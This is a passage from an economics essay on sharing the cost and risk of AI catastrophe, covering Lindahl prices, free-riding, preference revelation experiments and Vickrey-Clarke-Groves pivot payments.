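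xᵢ + tᵢS = yᵢ.

These are Lindahl prices, and the outcome is a Lindahl equilibrium, if everyone chooses the same S and the prices add up to the cost of a unit (Σtᵢ = m).

Each person buys safety until one more unit is worth exactly its price to them, which means that MRSᵢ = tᵢ. Adding this up over everyone gives

ΣMRSᵢ = Σtᵢ = m,

which is the Samuelson rule. If Ana, Ben and Carla would give up $100, $300 and $600 for a small cut in risk that costs $1,000, those amounts are their Lindahl prices.

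A second proof of efficiency needs no calculus. Suppose another outcome would be better for someone and worse for no one. Anyone who prefers it can't afford it at their own price, or they would have chosen it. For everyone else, it costs at least as much as their income. The outcome therefore costs more than everyone's combined income, so the society can't afford it. The lecture slides *Public goods Part One* (2015) describe this as a form of the first theorem of welfare economics, under which competitive markets are efficient.

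### Unanimous consent

Lindahl's teacher, Knut Wicksell, thought nobody should have to pay for a public service that is of no use to them, and wanted taxes that everyone would agree to. Hammond and Villar (1998), in *Efficiency with Non-Convexities*, distinguish Wicksell's negative consensus from Lindahl's positive one. Under negative consensus, people stop when no further change, together with the taxes to pay for it, would win everyone's approval. Under positive consensus, everyone wants the same outcome at their own individual price.

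Suppose we apply Wicksell's test to the example of the bold group A and the cautious group B, so that the AI may run only if both groups prefer the deal to having no AI. If B gets the whole benefit of the deal, A pays B 18 percent of its consumption and the AI runs for 5.0 years. If A gets the whole benefit, B pays A 9 percent and the AI runs for 8.4 years. Without any payment, it runs for 7.1 years. Unanimous consent limits the efficient risk to between 4.9 and 8.0 percent, but it doesn't determine how the groups divide the benefit. These figures, like the others for the two groups, come from extending Jones's model and don't appear in any paper.

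A Lindahl equilibrium would also help to hold an agreement together. *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods* (Foley 1970) proves that the equilibrium lies in the core, which means that no group could make all its members better off by leaving and using only its own resources. A group that leaves has to pay the full cost of any safety it buys, whereas outsiders paid part of that cost under the agreement. Since the members already had the best they could afford at their lower Lindahl prices, they can't all do better alone.

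The core may contain many other outcomes too, even in a very large population. Free bargaining therefore need not end at Lindahl's.

### Negative prices

For a public bad, people who dislike the risk have negative Lindahl prices, so they receive money for each unit of it. When the Samuelson rule holds, a common fund that received all the growth from extra risk would have just enough to pay each person their marginal rate of substitution.

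In the two-group example, growth raises everyone's consumption directly, so transfers are needed only where that growth is more or less than a person needs to make up for the danger. At 7.1 years, each member of A has 3.3 percent of their consumption to spare, or about $2,700 a year, and each member of B falls short by the same amount. The Lindahl price of one more year of AI is therefore about $2,700 for each member of A and minus $2,700 for each member of B.

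Negative prices work only if people can't dispose of the bad for free. If a landfill owner could make rubbish vanish at no cost, they would accept any amount of it for any payment, however small. *Existence of Equilibria in Large Competitive Markets with Bads* (2025) makes the general point that negative prices, which can give people a reason to control bads, are inconsistent with free disposal. Nobody can dispose of catastrophe risk, but the owner of a good shelter comes closest, because they could collect payment for the full risk while bearing only part of it.

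Foley's result, however, depends on outsiders' prices being zero or more. If B's price is negative, A gains by leaving the agreement, because A stops paying B while B still bears the danger. A could run the AI for 40 years and pay nothing. Bergstrom and Rader's *An economic approach to social choice* gives an example in which no Lindahl equilibrium lies in one version of the core. It also shows that Foley's result holds again if groups have only limited power to harm others. For AI, that limit would have to come from a law or treaty that stops developers from going ahead without an agreement.

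In *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) found almost no earlier work on Lindahl equilibrium for public bads. They credit the first clear definition to Tao and Zheng's *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025), but strengthen it because Tao and Zheng's version can allow waste when some people are indifferent between the options.

Their own results show that such an equilibrium can be unfair. In their model, people choose a lottery over harmful options and can't pay each other. Suppose option 1 would harm ten people and option 2 would harm one other person. In the only equilibrium where everyone bears some of the cost, option 1 has a probability of 10/11. Each person must bear a burden with the same total price. The ten people split the price of option 1, so it needs a much higher probability for each of them to reach that total, which makes a larger group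 more likely to be harmed.

Cookson and colleagues get much fairer results when the options include, for each person, one that puts the whole burden on that person. Catastrophe risk has no such option, because nobody can take on the danger of extinction for everyone else. The perverse result may not carry over to schemes that use money, but it is a reason not to assume that results for public goods also hold for public bads.

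### Why one price per year fails

The simplest scheme would have A pay B a constant $2,700 for each year beyond 7.1, and B pay A the same amount for each year short of 7.1. This gives B the right incentive, because each extra year is worse for B than the one before, but it does not give A the right incentive.

| Years of AI use so far | A's consumption | Most that A would pay for one more year |
|---|---|---|
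| 0 | $40,000 | $1,600 |
| 7.1 | $82,000 | $2,700 |
| 20 | $296,000 | $5,900 |
| 30 | $803,000 | $8,000 |
| 40 | $2.2 million | $0 |

The middle column shows consumption per year, and the last shows a yearly payment for the rest of A's life. As a share of consumption, A's offer falls steadily from 4 percent to zero. But consumption grows 10 percent a year, so the offer in dollars rises for the first 30 years.

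At a constant price of $2,700, A loses on each year before 7.1 and gains on each year soon after, so its net gain is at a minimum at 7.1 years, not a maximum. A would rather have no AI and take B's money than have 7.1 years of AI, and would most like to continue for more than 40 years. No other constant price can support 7.1 years, because only $2,700 equals the marginal year's value to each group.

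The solution is to set a price for each possible length of the run instead of a price per year. Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti define Lindahl prices in this general way in *Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship* (2025), giving each person a separate price for each alternative.

In one of their examples, a single buyer values one object at 4 and two at 6, and a firm can make one for 4 or two for 5. Making both is efficient. The buyer will take the second object only if the price per object is at most 2, but the firm needs at least 2.5 per object to cover its costs, so no constant price works. A price of 4 for one object and 5.5 for both does work.

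Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that such prices always exist in their model. If each person's price for every alternative equals its value to them, they gain nothing from any alternative and are willing to accept the efficient one. The firm's profit is then the total value minus the cost, which is highest for the efficient alternative. Their model assumes quasilinear utility and no negative values or prices, but the same method works for A and B. The following payments, per person and per year, make 7.1 years the best choice for both groups.

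| Years of AI use | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 4.5 | B pays A between $2,100 and $5,800 |
| 7.1 | none |
| 10 | A pays B between $9,500 and $24,300 |
| 20 | A pays B more than $90,000 |
| 40 | A pays B more than $1.07 million |

For a ten-year run, A would have to pay at least $9,500 and B could receive no more than $24,300, or that group would prefer ten years to 7.1. A suitable payment exists for every length, because otherwise both groups could gain by moving away from 7.1 years, and 7.1 years would not be efficient. In this schedule no money changes hands at the chosen length, and the prices only discourage each group from asking for a different length.

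The ranges show that Lindahl prices needn't be unique. In another example from Delacrétaz and colleagues, a paper costs 4 to write and is worth 3 to Paul and 2 to William. Paul's price can be anything from 2 to 3 and William's anything from 1 to 2, as long as the prices total at least 4. Each person's lowest possible price equals their pivot payment, a charge economists use to encourage honest reports.

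### Non-convexity

A constant price works best when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, or each extra unit of a bad does more harm than the one before. Economists call such cases convex. A's preferences over years of AI are non-convex, and victims' preferences over public bads can be non-convex too.

Suppose each unit of smoke from a factory costs a laundry $20,000, so that five units wipe out its $100,000 profit and it closes. Further smoke does it no harm. If the laundry can sell rights to pollute for $10,000 a unit, it loses money by selling a few, but it can sell 100, close down and collect $1 million. At any price above zero, the laundry wants to sell an unlimited number of rights, while the factory wants to buy a limited number. At a price of zero the laundry sells none, so no price makes supply equal demand.

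Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, argued that such non-convexities are inherent in harm to others and cause the markets that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed for it to fail. Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental Nonconvexities in Arrovian Markets and a Coasian Solution*, accept that these markets fail but attribute the failure to the markets' structure rather than to the harm itself. They define property rights explicitly and let people trade the harmful activity directly. If the laundry in the example has a limited number of rights, it can't keep selling them indefinitely. Conley and Smith (2004), in *Existence and Efficiency of a Price-Taking Equilibrium in an Economy*, extend the approach to firms that suffer harm and consumers who cause it, and prove that an equilibrium exists.

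The probability of a catastrophe can't exceed 100 percent, which limits how much risk can be sold, but this limit doesn't make A's preferences convex.

Price schedules offer a more general answer. Hammond and Villar adapt an idea that Andreu Mas-Colell published in 1980 and let each person's charge depend in any way on the public decision. They still find that equilibria are efficient and, under suitable conditions, that prices can support any efficient outcome. But they exclude decisions so bad for someone that nothing could compensate that person. In the two-group example, this excludes every run longer than 14.4 years, since nothing could then compensate B.

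### Who sets the prices, and who pays?

Samuelson objected in 1955 that there was "something circular and unsatisfactory" about constructions like Lindahl's. To set the prices, someone must already know what every person would give up at every level of risk. Anyone who knew that could calculate the efficient level without the prices. The objection is right about using Lindahl equilibrium to find the efficient level of risk, but the prices could still be useful once that level is known, because they show who would have to pay whom for everyone to agree to it.

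People also have little reason to take their prices as given. One shopper among thousands can't change the price of bread, but a Lindahl price applies to a single person and depends on that person's preferences, so they can try to get a better price by misstating what they want.

Giving everyone a right to safety would create a monopoly problem, because a developer would need permission from every person on Earth and each would be the only seller of their own permission. Chari and Jones (1991), in *A Reconsideration of the Problem of Social Cost*, show that markets in such rights are unlikely to work well for pure public goods or global externalities. Suppose the AI would bring a net gain of $10 trillion, or $1,250 for each of 8 billion people. If everyone held out for $1,300 more than the risk cost them, the deal would collapse. Chari and Jones are more optimistic about local harms, which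 require fewer permissions.

The remaining objection is that Lindahl prices need a way to exclude people who don't pay. A town can keep them out of a swimming pool, but it can't exclude them from a reduction in extinction risk that their neighbours have paid for. A government can get around this by making the payments compulsory, as it does with taxes. But it is then assuming the consent that Wicksell wanted people to give, and if it misjudges their preferences, they can't correct the mistake by refusing to pay.

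### Paying people for the risk from AI

The "apocalypse insurance" proposal would apply similar reasoning to AI companies. Companies would pay each person in advance for the risk to their life, because ordinary liability insurance would be useless if nobody survived to make a claim. A company would pay more if its conduct was more dangerous, which would give it a reason to be careful or to stop.

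The payment for a risk of one percentage point would be at least $27,000 for a person with the OECD's worldwide average value of a statistical life. For 8 billion people, the payments would total about $216 trillion, which is seven times the yearly GDP of the United States.

If AI delivers the growth in Jones's example, though, the economy as a whole could afford to compensate people for the risk. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, people would at first need 6 percent more consumption to make up for each year of exposure, and growth would provide 10 percent.

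The companies might not be able to pay even when the risk is worth taking. If they kept half of the 10 percent gain and the public got the other half, they would have only 5 percent to pay for a risk that costs 6, so they would stop, although everyone could gain by continuing. The correct charge would be only 1 percent, because the public has already received 5 of the 6. But companies would then have a strong incentive to exaggerate the public's gain, and the size of the risk is already in dispute.

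The proposal would let companies borrow against their future success. Critics reply that a company could promise everyone a share of an immense future fortune and carry on as before. In principle, such a promise still has value. People can use the money only if they survive, so they lose nothing if a catastrophe voids the promise. The main weaknesses are that people may not believe the company will pay once it controls the fortune, and that many older people would die of other causes before it paid.

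A simpler option would be for the government to tax the profits from AI and pay everyone the same dividend. This could win over people who bear the danger but get little of the growth, such as a worker whose consumption grows at half the average rate. It wouldn't settle the dispute between A and B, who have the same income and would get the same dividend. Lindahl's scheme would pay only the cautious, which would give everyone a reason to claim to be cautious.

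Some people might not accept the risk for any payment. At γ = 2, the highest risk that a payment could make acceptable falls from about 14 percent at average consumption to about 7 percent at twice the average and 1.4 percent at ten times the average. If the companies needed everyone's consent, a single rich and cautious person could stop them. A government could instead set a standard payment and impose it, much as it does when it takes land for a railway. Some people would then receive too little to make up for the risk, including those for whom no payment would be enough.

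The payment compensates people for bearing the risk, so it can be worthwhile even though those who die lose the money too. Most people who accept a small risk live to spend it, and the factor of 1 − p in the marginal rate of substitution already allows for the chance that they die.

Pay for dangerous work is still an imperfect guide to the right amount. A miner who dies can leave the extra wages to a family, and may have taken the job for their sake. Extinction would leave no family to inherit them. Values of a statistical life estimated from such jobs may therefore be too low for this risk, even for people who care only about themselves and those closest to them.

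## Why people would misstate their tolerance of risk

Lindahl's scheme charges or pays people according to their tolerance of risk, which nobody else can observe and which they may prefer to hide. They can also keep their money and let others pay for safety. Economists call both kinds of behaviour free-riding. A tax prevents the second by making people contribute, but not the first, because it doesn't reveal how much safety is worth to them.

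### Contributing too little

Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the first clear English statement of the problem to a 1939 footnote by Richard Musgrave. Musgrave argued that when many people share the cost of a service, a person who pays less barely affects the total, and so saves money without provoking retaliation. If everyone does this, the service shrinks. The Italian economist De Viti de Marco had dismissed people who behave this way as a "pathological group". James Buchanan brought the term "free rider" into public finance in 1964.

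Jones's model of safety spending can show how weak the incentive to contribute is. The version below, in which each person chooses their own spending, is an extension and not part of the 2025 paper. Suppose a person with income y gives x, while everyone else together gives X. Their welfare is

u(y − x) + [1 − p(X + x)]W,

where W is again the value of the rest of their life. Their first dollar is worth giving only if

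[−p′(X)] × W/u′(y) > 1.

The left side is what the extra safety from one dollar is worth to the person who gives it. The test for the whole country multiplies this by N, the number of people who benefit. Jones puts the country's figure at about 3 in the baseline. Divided by 340 million people, that is about 0.000000009. A selfish person would get less than a millionth of a cent's worth of safety for each dollar, so they would give nothing.

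Giving nothing is also the best choice whatever other people do. In the model, each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before, so a person's dollar achieves even less when others give more.

Being more afraid makes little difference to what a person gains from paying for safety. If a catastrophe were certain without safety spending, each dollar spent would buy the country about $300 worth of safety, but each person would still get less than a millionth of a dollar's worth. Being rich makes little difference either. If the value of life rises in proportion to income, someone 10,000 times as rich as the average would get about a hundredth of a cent's worth of safety per dollar.

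With all ten years of cost included, the country's figure falls below 1 in the baseline, so the country shouldn't spend anything and nobody is free-riding. At a risk of 5 percent, the figure is 2.1 and the best amount to spend is 8.3 percent of GDP, or about $7,000 per person each year. A selfish person would vote for a tax of that size but give nothing voluntarily, because the tax would bring in 340 million payments and a gift would bring in only one.

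Some people would give because they care about others. At a 5 percent risk, the first dollar is worth giving for anyone who values the lives of 340 million strangers about half as much as their own. Musgrave thought that assuming people are purely selfish is as unrealistic as assuming they are purely altruistic.

Jones calls the outcome without government intervention "almost certainly Pareto inefficient" and asks whether to tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. A tax would make everyone in a country contribute, though each country could still leave other countries to pay for the research. To set the tax at the right level, the government would need to know what safety is worth to everyone who pays.

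### False signals

Someone who pretends not to care about catastrophe risk gets the same protection as everyone else and may pay less for it, whereas someone who pretends not to want bread goes without bread. Samuelson concluded in 1954 that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", in a passage that Delacrétaz and colleagues quote.

Ana, Ben and Carla would give up $100, $300 and $600 for a cut in risk that costs $700. Suppose they split the cost in proportion to the values they report. If all three are honest, Carla pays $420. If Carla reports $300 instead of $600, the reported values still add up to $700, so the group still pays for the cut and Carla pays only $300. But if all three halve their reports, the total is only $500, so the group rejects the cut and misses out on a net gain of $300.

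A lie is less likely to change the decision in a large population. The safety measure worth $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans costs $100 billion, or $294 each. One person who reports zero saves $294 and has almost no chance of blocking the measure, which would still pass if 70 percent of people did the same. The honest 30 percent would then pay about $980 each, nearly the full value of the measure to them. If slightly more than 70 percent reported zero, the measure would fail.

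According to Hammond, Samuelson considered indoctrinating everyone to behave like a "parametric decentralized bureaucrat", who would report honestly even against their own interests, but didn't expect people to obey. In 1955, Samuelson wrote of the "fatal inability" of any decentralized market or voting system to find the best outcome. That was too pessimistic, since economists later found payment rules that make honesty worthwhile under some conditions. But it is a fair criticism of a system that simply asks people and charges them according to their answers.

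### How the payment rule changes the lie

Samuelson was thinking of people who understate how much they want something because they have to pay for what they say they want. Under other rules, people have reason to exaggerate how much they want it.

| Payment rule | Cautious people | Bold people |
|---|---|---|
| People who report more fear pay more for safety | Understate their fear | Understate their fear |
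| People who report more fear get more compensation for risk | Overstate their fear | Overstate their fear |
| Everyone pays the same fixed charge for safety | Overstate their fear if safety is worth more to them than the charge | Understate their fear if safety is worth less to them than the charge |
| Nobody pays or receives anything | Overstate their fear | Understate their fear |

Suppose AI developers expect to gain $500 billion from a project that raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage point, and they offer each American whatever compensation that person asks for. Suppose also that $1,000 would actually be enough for each person, or $340 billion in total. Someone who asks for $2,000 adds only $1,000 to the total and will probably get the money. But if the average claim is more than about $1,470, the total exceeds the developers' gain and the deal fails.

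Across published studies, people demand on average about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. People misstating their values strategically may explain part of this gap, but limited wealth and dislike of losses could produce it even if everyone answered honestly.

People can exaggerate without penalty when no money changes hands. Suppose a planner asks groups A and B for their risk aversion, γ, and uses their answers to calculate the efficient running time of the AI. These figures, like the earlier ones for the two groups, extend Jones's model. Honest answers of 1 from A and 2 from B give 7.1 years. B prefers 4.5 years and can get it by claiming a γ of about 2.7. A prefers 40 years, but even if A claims a γ of zero, as though an extra dollar were worth the same however rich A became, the time rises only to 9.5 years. B can cancel out that increase by claiming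 a γ of about 3.

Lying helps cautious people more in this example because they can claim to value their lives at any amount, however high, while bold people can't claim a value below zero. If both groups exaggerate, the result is the same as if B had a veto.

Developers can also mislead the planner, because they know best what slowing down would cost. If a government paid them to slow down, they would have reason to overstate the cost. Delacrétaz and colleagues treat a firm's costs as private information, as they do other people's preferences.

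### An experiment with Swedish television

Bohm (1972), in *Estimating the demand for public goods*, tested whether people change their reports when the payment rule changes. In November 1969, the Swedish broadcasting company invited a random sample of 605 Stockholm residents to an interview, and about 200 took part. Each participant received 50 kronor, then worth about $10, and had to state the most they would pay to watch a new half-hour comedy programme. The organizers said they would show it if the stated amounts together covered the cost of 500 kronor. Each group of participants faced a different payment rule.

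| Group | What each person would pay | People | Average stated value (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The amount they stated | 23 | 7.61 |
| II | A percentage of that amount | 29 | 8.84 |
| III | An amount that a lottery would determine | 29 | 7.29 |
| IV | 5 kronor | 37 | 7.73 |
| V | Nothing, because taxpayers would cover the cost | 39 | 8.78 |
| VI | Nothing, because the question was hypothetical | 54 | 10.19 |

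If people were good at lying in their own interest, group I would have given much lower values than group V. The difference was only 15 percent. Bohm found no significant difference between any two of the first four groups, and concluded that the risk of misrepresentation "may have been exaggerated".

The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The groups were small and the answers varied widely, so the experiment would probably have missed a difference between groups I and V of less than about 3 kronor, or 40 percent of group I's average. The organizers also explained to four of the groups how they could gain by lying and why they shouldn't, and described honesty to groups IV and V as something of a duty. They pretended that many other groups were taking part at the same time, and showed the programme regardless of the answers.

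Nobody knew what the programme was really worth to the viewers, either. Group VI's hypothetical answers were about 30 percent higher than the average of the first four groups. This could mean that people exaggerate when they don't expect to pay, or that people who do expect to pay all understate by a similar amount. Group VI then bid real money for a limited number of seats, and the average bid was 10.33 kronor, almost the same as the average hypothetical answer. But they may have wanted to be consistent with the figures they had just given.

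In a later experiment, students had to say what they would pay towards buying their professor's forthcoming book. They understated its value to them, but by much less than economists had expected from the theory of free-riding.

### Games with real money

Economists have much more evidence about contributions to public goods, because in a laboratory they can set exactly what the good is worth to each player. In a typical game, four people receive $5 each and privately choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each dollar a player gives returns 50 cents to that player and 50 cents to each of the others. If everyone gives everything, they all leave with $10, but each player does best by giving nothing. Players in such games usually give 40 to 60 percent of their money at first.

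Players in public goods experiments give less as they gain experience. Isaac, Walker and Thomas ran ten-round games in 1984 with groups of four or ten people. When each dollar contributed returned 30 cents to the giver, contributions fell from 43 percent of players' money in the first round to 17 percent in the last, but when it returned 75 cents, contributions stayed close to 60 percent. In an experiment by Isaac, McCue and Plott, groups earned about half of the highest possible payoff in the first round and 9 percent of it by the fifth.

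One explanation is that players give early on to encourage others and stop when the end is near. James Andreoni tested this in 1988 by keeping some groups together for ten rounds and reshuffling others after every round. Players in the reshuffled groups had no reason to build a reputation, yet they gave 41 percent of their money on average, compared with 33 percent for players in fixed groups. Strategy therefore can't be the whole explanation for early generosity.

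Talking makes people much more likely to cooperate. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee found in 1977 that 31 percent of people contributed when they couldn't discuss the choice, and 72 percent when they could. David Sally pooled 130 versions of such games from 37 studies in 1992 and also found more cooperation when players had discussions, made promises or heard moral appeals.

In one set of games, increasing the fundraising target from 10 to 20 tokens raised contributions from 53 to 73 percent of players' money, but the share of groups that reached the target fell from 85 to 39 percent.

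### What small stakes can show

These games refute the idea that everyone gives nothing and lies whenever they would gain from it. But players got back 30 or 75 cents on each dollar they contributed, while the equivalent return to an individual on a dollar for AI safety in Jones's model is about 0.000000009 of a dollar. Games with groups of 40 and 100 people give some hope, because contributions held up when the return fell from 75 to 30 cents. They fell significantly when it dropped to 3 cents, which is still more than three million times the return in Jones's model.

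Subjects in a laboratory also give up little money by being generous or honest. Members of Bohm's group I could have saved about $1.50 each by reporting zero. A person who gives up $1.50 to be honest might not do so if it meant losing $7,000 a year. Eight people around a table can exchange promises, which isn't practical among 340 million.

On the other hand, people may take a question about human survival more seriously than one about a comedy programme. Players in laboratory games risk only a few dollars and know what the public good is worth to them. Nobody has run an experiment in which people contribute a large part of their income to reducing a real risk of extinction, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

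### When honest answers pay

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves, economists who study the incentives in surveys, call a question consequential if people think their answers might affect a decision they care about. If a question isn't consequential, people gain nothing by lying, but they also have no reason to think hard. When a question is consequential, their incentive to be honest depends on how the researcher asks it.

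A yes-or-no vote on a single measure with a fixed, compulsory cost gives people an incentive to vote honestly. Suppose a safety programme costs everyone $294 and a majority decides. Someone who values it at $1,000 can't gain by voting no, because their vote matters only if the others are tied, and then they want the programme to win. Someone who values it at $100 likewise can't gain by voting yes. A survey can create the same incentive if people believe the government will follow the result and collect the money.

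Some survey questions give people a reason to answer untruthfully. If researchers ask for the most a person would pay for a programme, and the person expects a fixed tax, someone who wants the programme has an incentive to name a huge sum, and someone who doesn't has an incentive to say zero. If payment is voluntary, people who want the programme have an incentive to say they will donate, so that fundraising starts, and then let others pay. With three or more options, some people may get a better result by backing their second choice, as in elections.

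A yes-or-no question shows only whether a person values the programme at more or less than the stated price. Researchers can ask different people about different prices to estimate how these values vary, but the Samuelson rule needs their sum, which can depend on the few people who value the programme most. If 99 percent of people would pay $500 and 1 percent would pay $50,000, the average is $995, almost twice what the typical person would pay. A survey of 1,000 people would include only about ten from the cautious minority, and might not include a price as high as $50,000.

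People can also answer honestly and still get the numbers wrong. Doubling the size of a cut in the risk of death should nearly double what people would pay for it, but survey answers usually rise by far less. Andersson and Svensson (2007), in *An Analysis of Willingness to Pay to Reduce Mortality Risk*, investigated whether the limits of people's reasoning are to blame. They gave 200 Swedish students a test of cognitive ability, then asked what they would pay for safer buses. The problem is probably worse for AI, because a cut of 0.01 percentage point in catastrophe risk is hard to picture.

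### What a free poll reveals

Opinion polls that ask whether AI development should go faster or slower are free to answer and usually don't mention a price. Respondents who expect the majority view to influence policy have no reason to lie about which they prefer, and most of those who expect no influence will probably still say what they think. These polls are therefore fairly good evidence of whether people want faster or slower development.

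A poll that asks whether people want slower AI development is poor evidence of how strongly they want it, because someone who would give up $10 a year for it and someone who would give up $10,000 choose the same answer. If the poll instead asks people to rate their concern from 1 to 10, those who hope to influence policy have a reason to choose one of the extremes. A calm person who puts the risk at 20 percent may also give the same rating as a frightened person who puts it at 1 percent.

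A poll can favor the wrong choice by an overwhelming majority even when everyone answers honestly. In the two-group example with 1 percent of people in the cautious group B, the efficient running time is 28.7 years. After 30 years, 99 percent of respondents would truthfully say that the AI should keep running, although the other 1 percent would by then give up more in total to stop it than the 99 percent would to continue.

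## Payment rules that make honest reports worthwhile

In the 1960s and 1970s, economists found a way to ask people what a public decision is worth to them without giving them a reason to understate or exaggerate. People pay only if their report changes the decision, and the amount depends on how much everyone else loses from the change.

William Vickrey described a charge of this kind for markets in 1961. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later developed versions for public goods, each unaware of the other's work. Economists call the method the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. In *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, Tideman and Tullock (1976) tried to explain it plainly to colleagues who had ignored it, and admitted that the charge was "bizarre".

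### The pivot payment

Suppose Dana, Eric and Fay must choose between a fast pace of AI development and a slow one. The fast pace is worth $50 more than the slow one to Dana and $20 more to Eric, but Fay would pay $60 to avoid it. If all three report these values, the fast pace wins by $10.

Each person then owes a pivot payment equal to the loss their report causes others by changing the decision. Without Dana, the slow pace would have won by $40, so Dana pays $40. Without Eric, the slow pace would have won by $10, so Eric pays $10. Fay's report doesn't change the decision, so Fay pays nothing.

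| Person | Value of the fast pace | Total of the others' values | Pivot payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | +$50 | −$40 | $40 | +$10 |
| Eric | +$20 | −$10 | $10 | +$10 |
| Fay | −$60 | +$70 | $0 | −$60 |

None of them can gain by lying. Dana gets the fast pace for $40 with any report above $40, so reporting $500 makes no difference. By reporting $30, Dana would save $40 but lose the fast pace, which is worth $50 to Dana. Eric is in the same position with a price of $10. Fay could stop the fast pace only by reporting a loss of more than $70, and would then owe $70 to avoid a loss of $60.

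The argument works for any number of people. Let v be the true value of the fast pace to one person, and R the sum of everyone else's reports. If R is negative, this person can bring about the fast pace by paying −R, for a gain of v + R. If R is positive, they can block it by paying R, for a gain of −(v + R). An honest report changes the decision exactly when the change is worth more to the person than the payment. This is true whether or not the others are honest, so economists call honesty a dominant strategy.

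### What happens to the money

The three gain a net $10 from the fast pace but pay $50 in charges. If that money leaves the group, they are $40 worse off in total than if they had chosen the slow pace without any charges.

Handing the money back to the voters would give them a reason to misreport. If the three shared it equally, Fay would receive $16.67 after an honest report. If Fay claimed a loss of $69 instead of $60, Dana's payment would rise to $49 and Eric's to $19, and Fay would receive $22.67. Tideman and Tullock therefore say that the money must be wasted or given to people who did not vote. They suggest that two towns could swap the money they collect.

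The problem shrinks in large groups because one person's report rarely changes the result. Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976), in *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*, studied a close decision in which people's values are spread evenly around zero. They found that total pivot payments grow only with the square root of the number of people. If the values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1,000, their formula gives a total of about $3.7 million for 340 million people, or roughly a cent each. Sharing the money equally does little harm in that case, since each person's best report gets closer to the truth as the group grows.

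### The loser's loss

Fay still loses $60, and a larger population doesn't change that. If the rule paid Fay whatever loss Fay reported, Fay could report $69 and collect it, because the fast pace would still win. In a population of millions, even people who want the fast pace could claim a loss and be paid for it, because one false claim would hardly ever change the decision.

A government could pay people a fixed sum based on something it can observe, such as age or income, without encouraging false reports. But among people with the same income, it would overpay the bold or underpay the cautious.

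Tideman and Tullock accept that losers go without compensation and point out that majority voting has the same fault. They consider a proposal to tear down one person's house to make a park, which would pass if the neighbours valued the park more than the owner valued the house. They suggest constitutional limits on what people may propose, such as a ban on taking property without reasonable compensation. For catastrophe risk, such a limit would amount to a right to safety, and someone would again have to work out how much compensation each person needed.

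### Pivot payments and Lindahl prices

Pivot payments are closely related to Lindahl prices, the personal prices at which everyone freely chooses the same amount of a public good. Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that a person's pivot payment equals the smallest Lindahl price that person could face. A person's price is lowest when everyone else pays as much as they are willing to, and not everyone can pay their lowest price at once.

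In the earlier example, a cut in risk costs $700 and is worth $100 to Ana, $300 to Ben and $600 to Carla. Ben and Carla could cover the whole cost, so Ana's smallest price is zero. Ana and Carla could too, so Ben's is also zero. Ana and Ben would pay at most $400, so Carla's smallest price is $300. The three pivot payments raise $300, leaving $400 of the cost unpaid.

The deficit is larger if the developers' cost is also private information. To have no reason to overstate it, they must receive the full $1,000 that the cut is worth to the others, which raises the deficit to $700. According to the theorem, the deficit disappears only if there is only one set of Lindahl prices that people could pay for the efficient choice.

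In a large country, the pivot payments would cover almost none of a measure's cost. No single report can change the decision on the $100 billion safety measure, which is worth $340 billion to Americans, so every pivot payment is zero and taxes would have to cover the whole cost.

Tideman and Tullock avoid a deficit by assigning everyone a share of the cost in advance and adding pivot payments on top. With equal shares of $233, Ana, Ben and Carla cover the cost, and Carla owes another $67 for changing the decision. But Ana pays $233 for something worth $100 to her, so the scheme works only if she can't refuse to take part.

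### What no rule can do

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that Groves's family of rules, which includes the pivot payment, is the only one that makes honesty a dominant strategy and always leads to the efficient decision. They also proved that no rule in this family balances its budget in every case.

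A case with two people shows why. Under any Groves rule, each person ends up with the total net gain, W, plus an amount that depends only on the other person's report. If the budget always balanced, their results would add up to W. W would then have to be the sum of one part that depends only on the first person's value and another that depends only on the second's.

Suppose each person's value is either +5 or −5. They should go ahead only if both values are positive, so W is 10 in that case and 0 in the other three. If W were a sum of two parts, each depending on only one person's value, then its total over the two cases where the people agree would equal its total over the two where they disagree. Those totals are 10 and 0, so W isn't such a sum and the budget can't always balance.

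Voluntary participation makes efficient decisions even harder to reach. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) consider a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, where each person alone knows how much they value the outcome. They prove that, if these values are independent, the chance that the group reaches an efficient yes falls to zero as the group grows.

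Suppose AI developers would gain $500 per person from a project, and the harm to each person is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $900. The average harm is $450, so with millions of people the project is almost certainly worthwhile. But someone who would suffer $100 of harm can claim $900 and barely change the chance that the project goes ahead. To get everyone's consent, the developers would have to offer each person about $900, which they can't afford. An offer of $500 would satisfy only five people in nine.

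Holding out for more money, which worries Chari and Jones, is therefore only part of the difficulty with giving everyone a veto. Even a skilled mediator with no stake in the deal couldn't solve the problem. In a Caltech thesis, the economist Paul Healy similarly concludes that if people are free to pay nothing and still enjoy what others pay for, no rule can move a large enough economy from its starting point.

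### Giving up dominant strategies

Groves and John Ledyard found a rule that balances the budget and leads to an efficient result, but honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Each person requests an amount to add to or subtract from the total level of safety. Everyone pays an equal share of the cost, plus a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between their request and the average of the other requests. Each payment is also adjusted by an amount that doesn't depend on the person's own request, so that the payments add up to the cost.

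If a unit of safety costs m and there are n people, each person's best request satisfies

MRSᵢ = m/n + k(qᵢ − q̄ᵢ),

where q̄ᵢ is the average of the other people's requests and k measures the strength of the penalty. The gaps between requests and averages cancel out over the whole group, so adding up the equations gives ΣMRSᵢ = m, the Samuelson rule.

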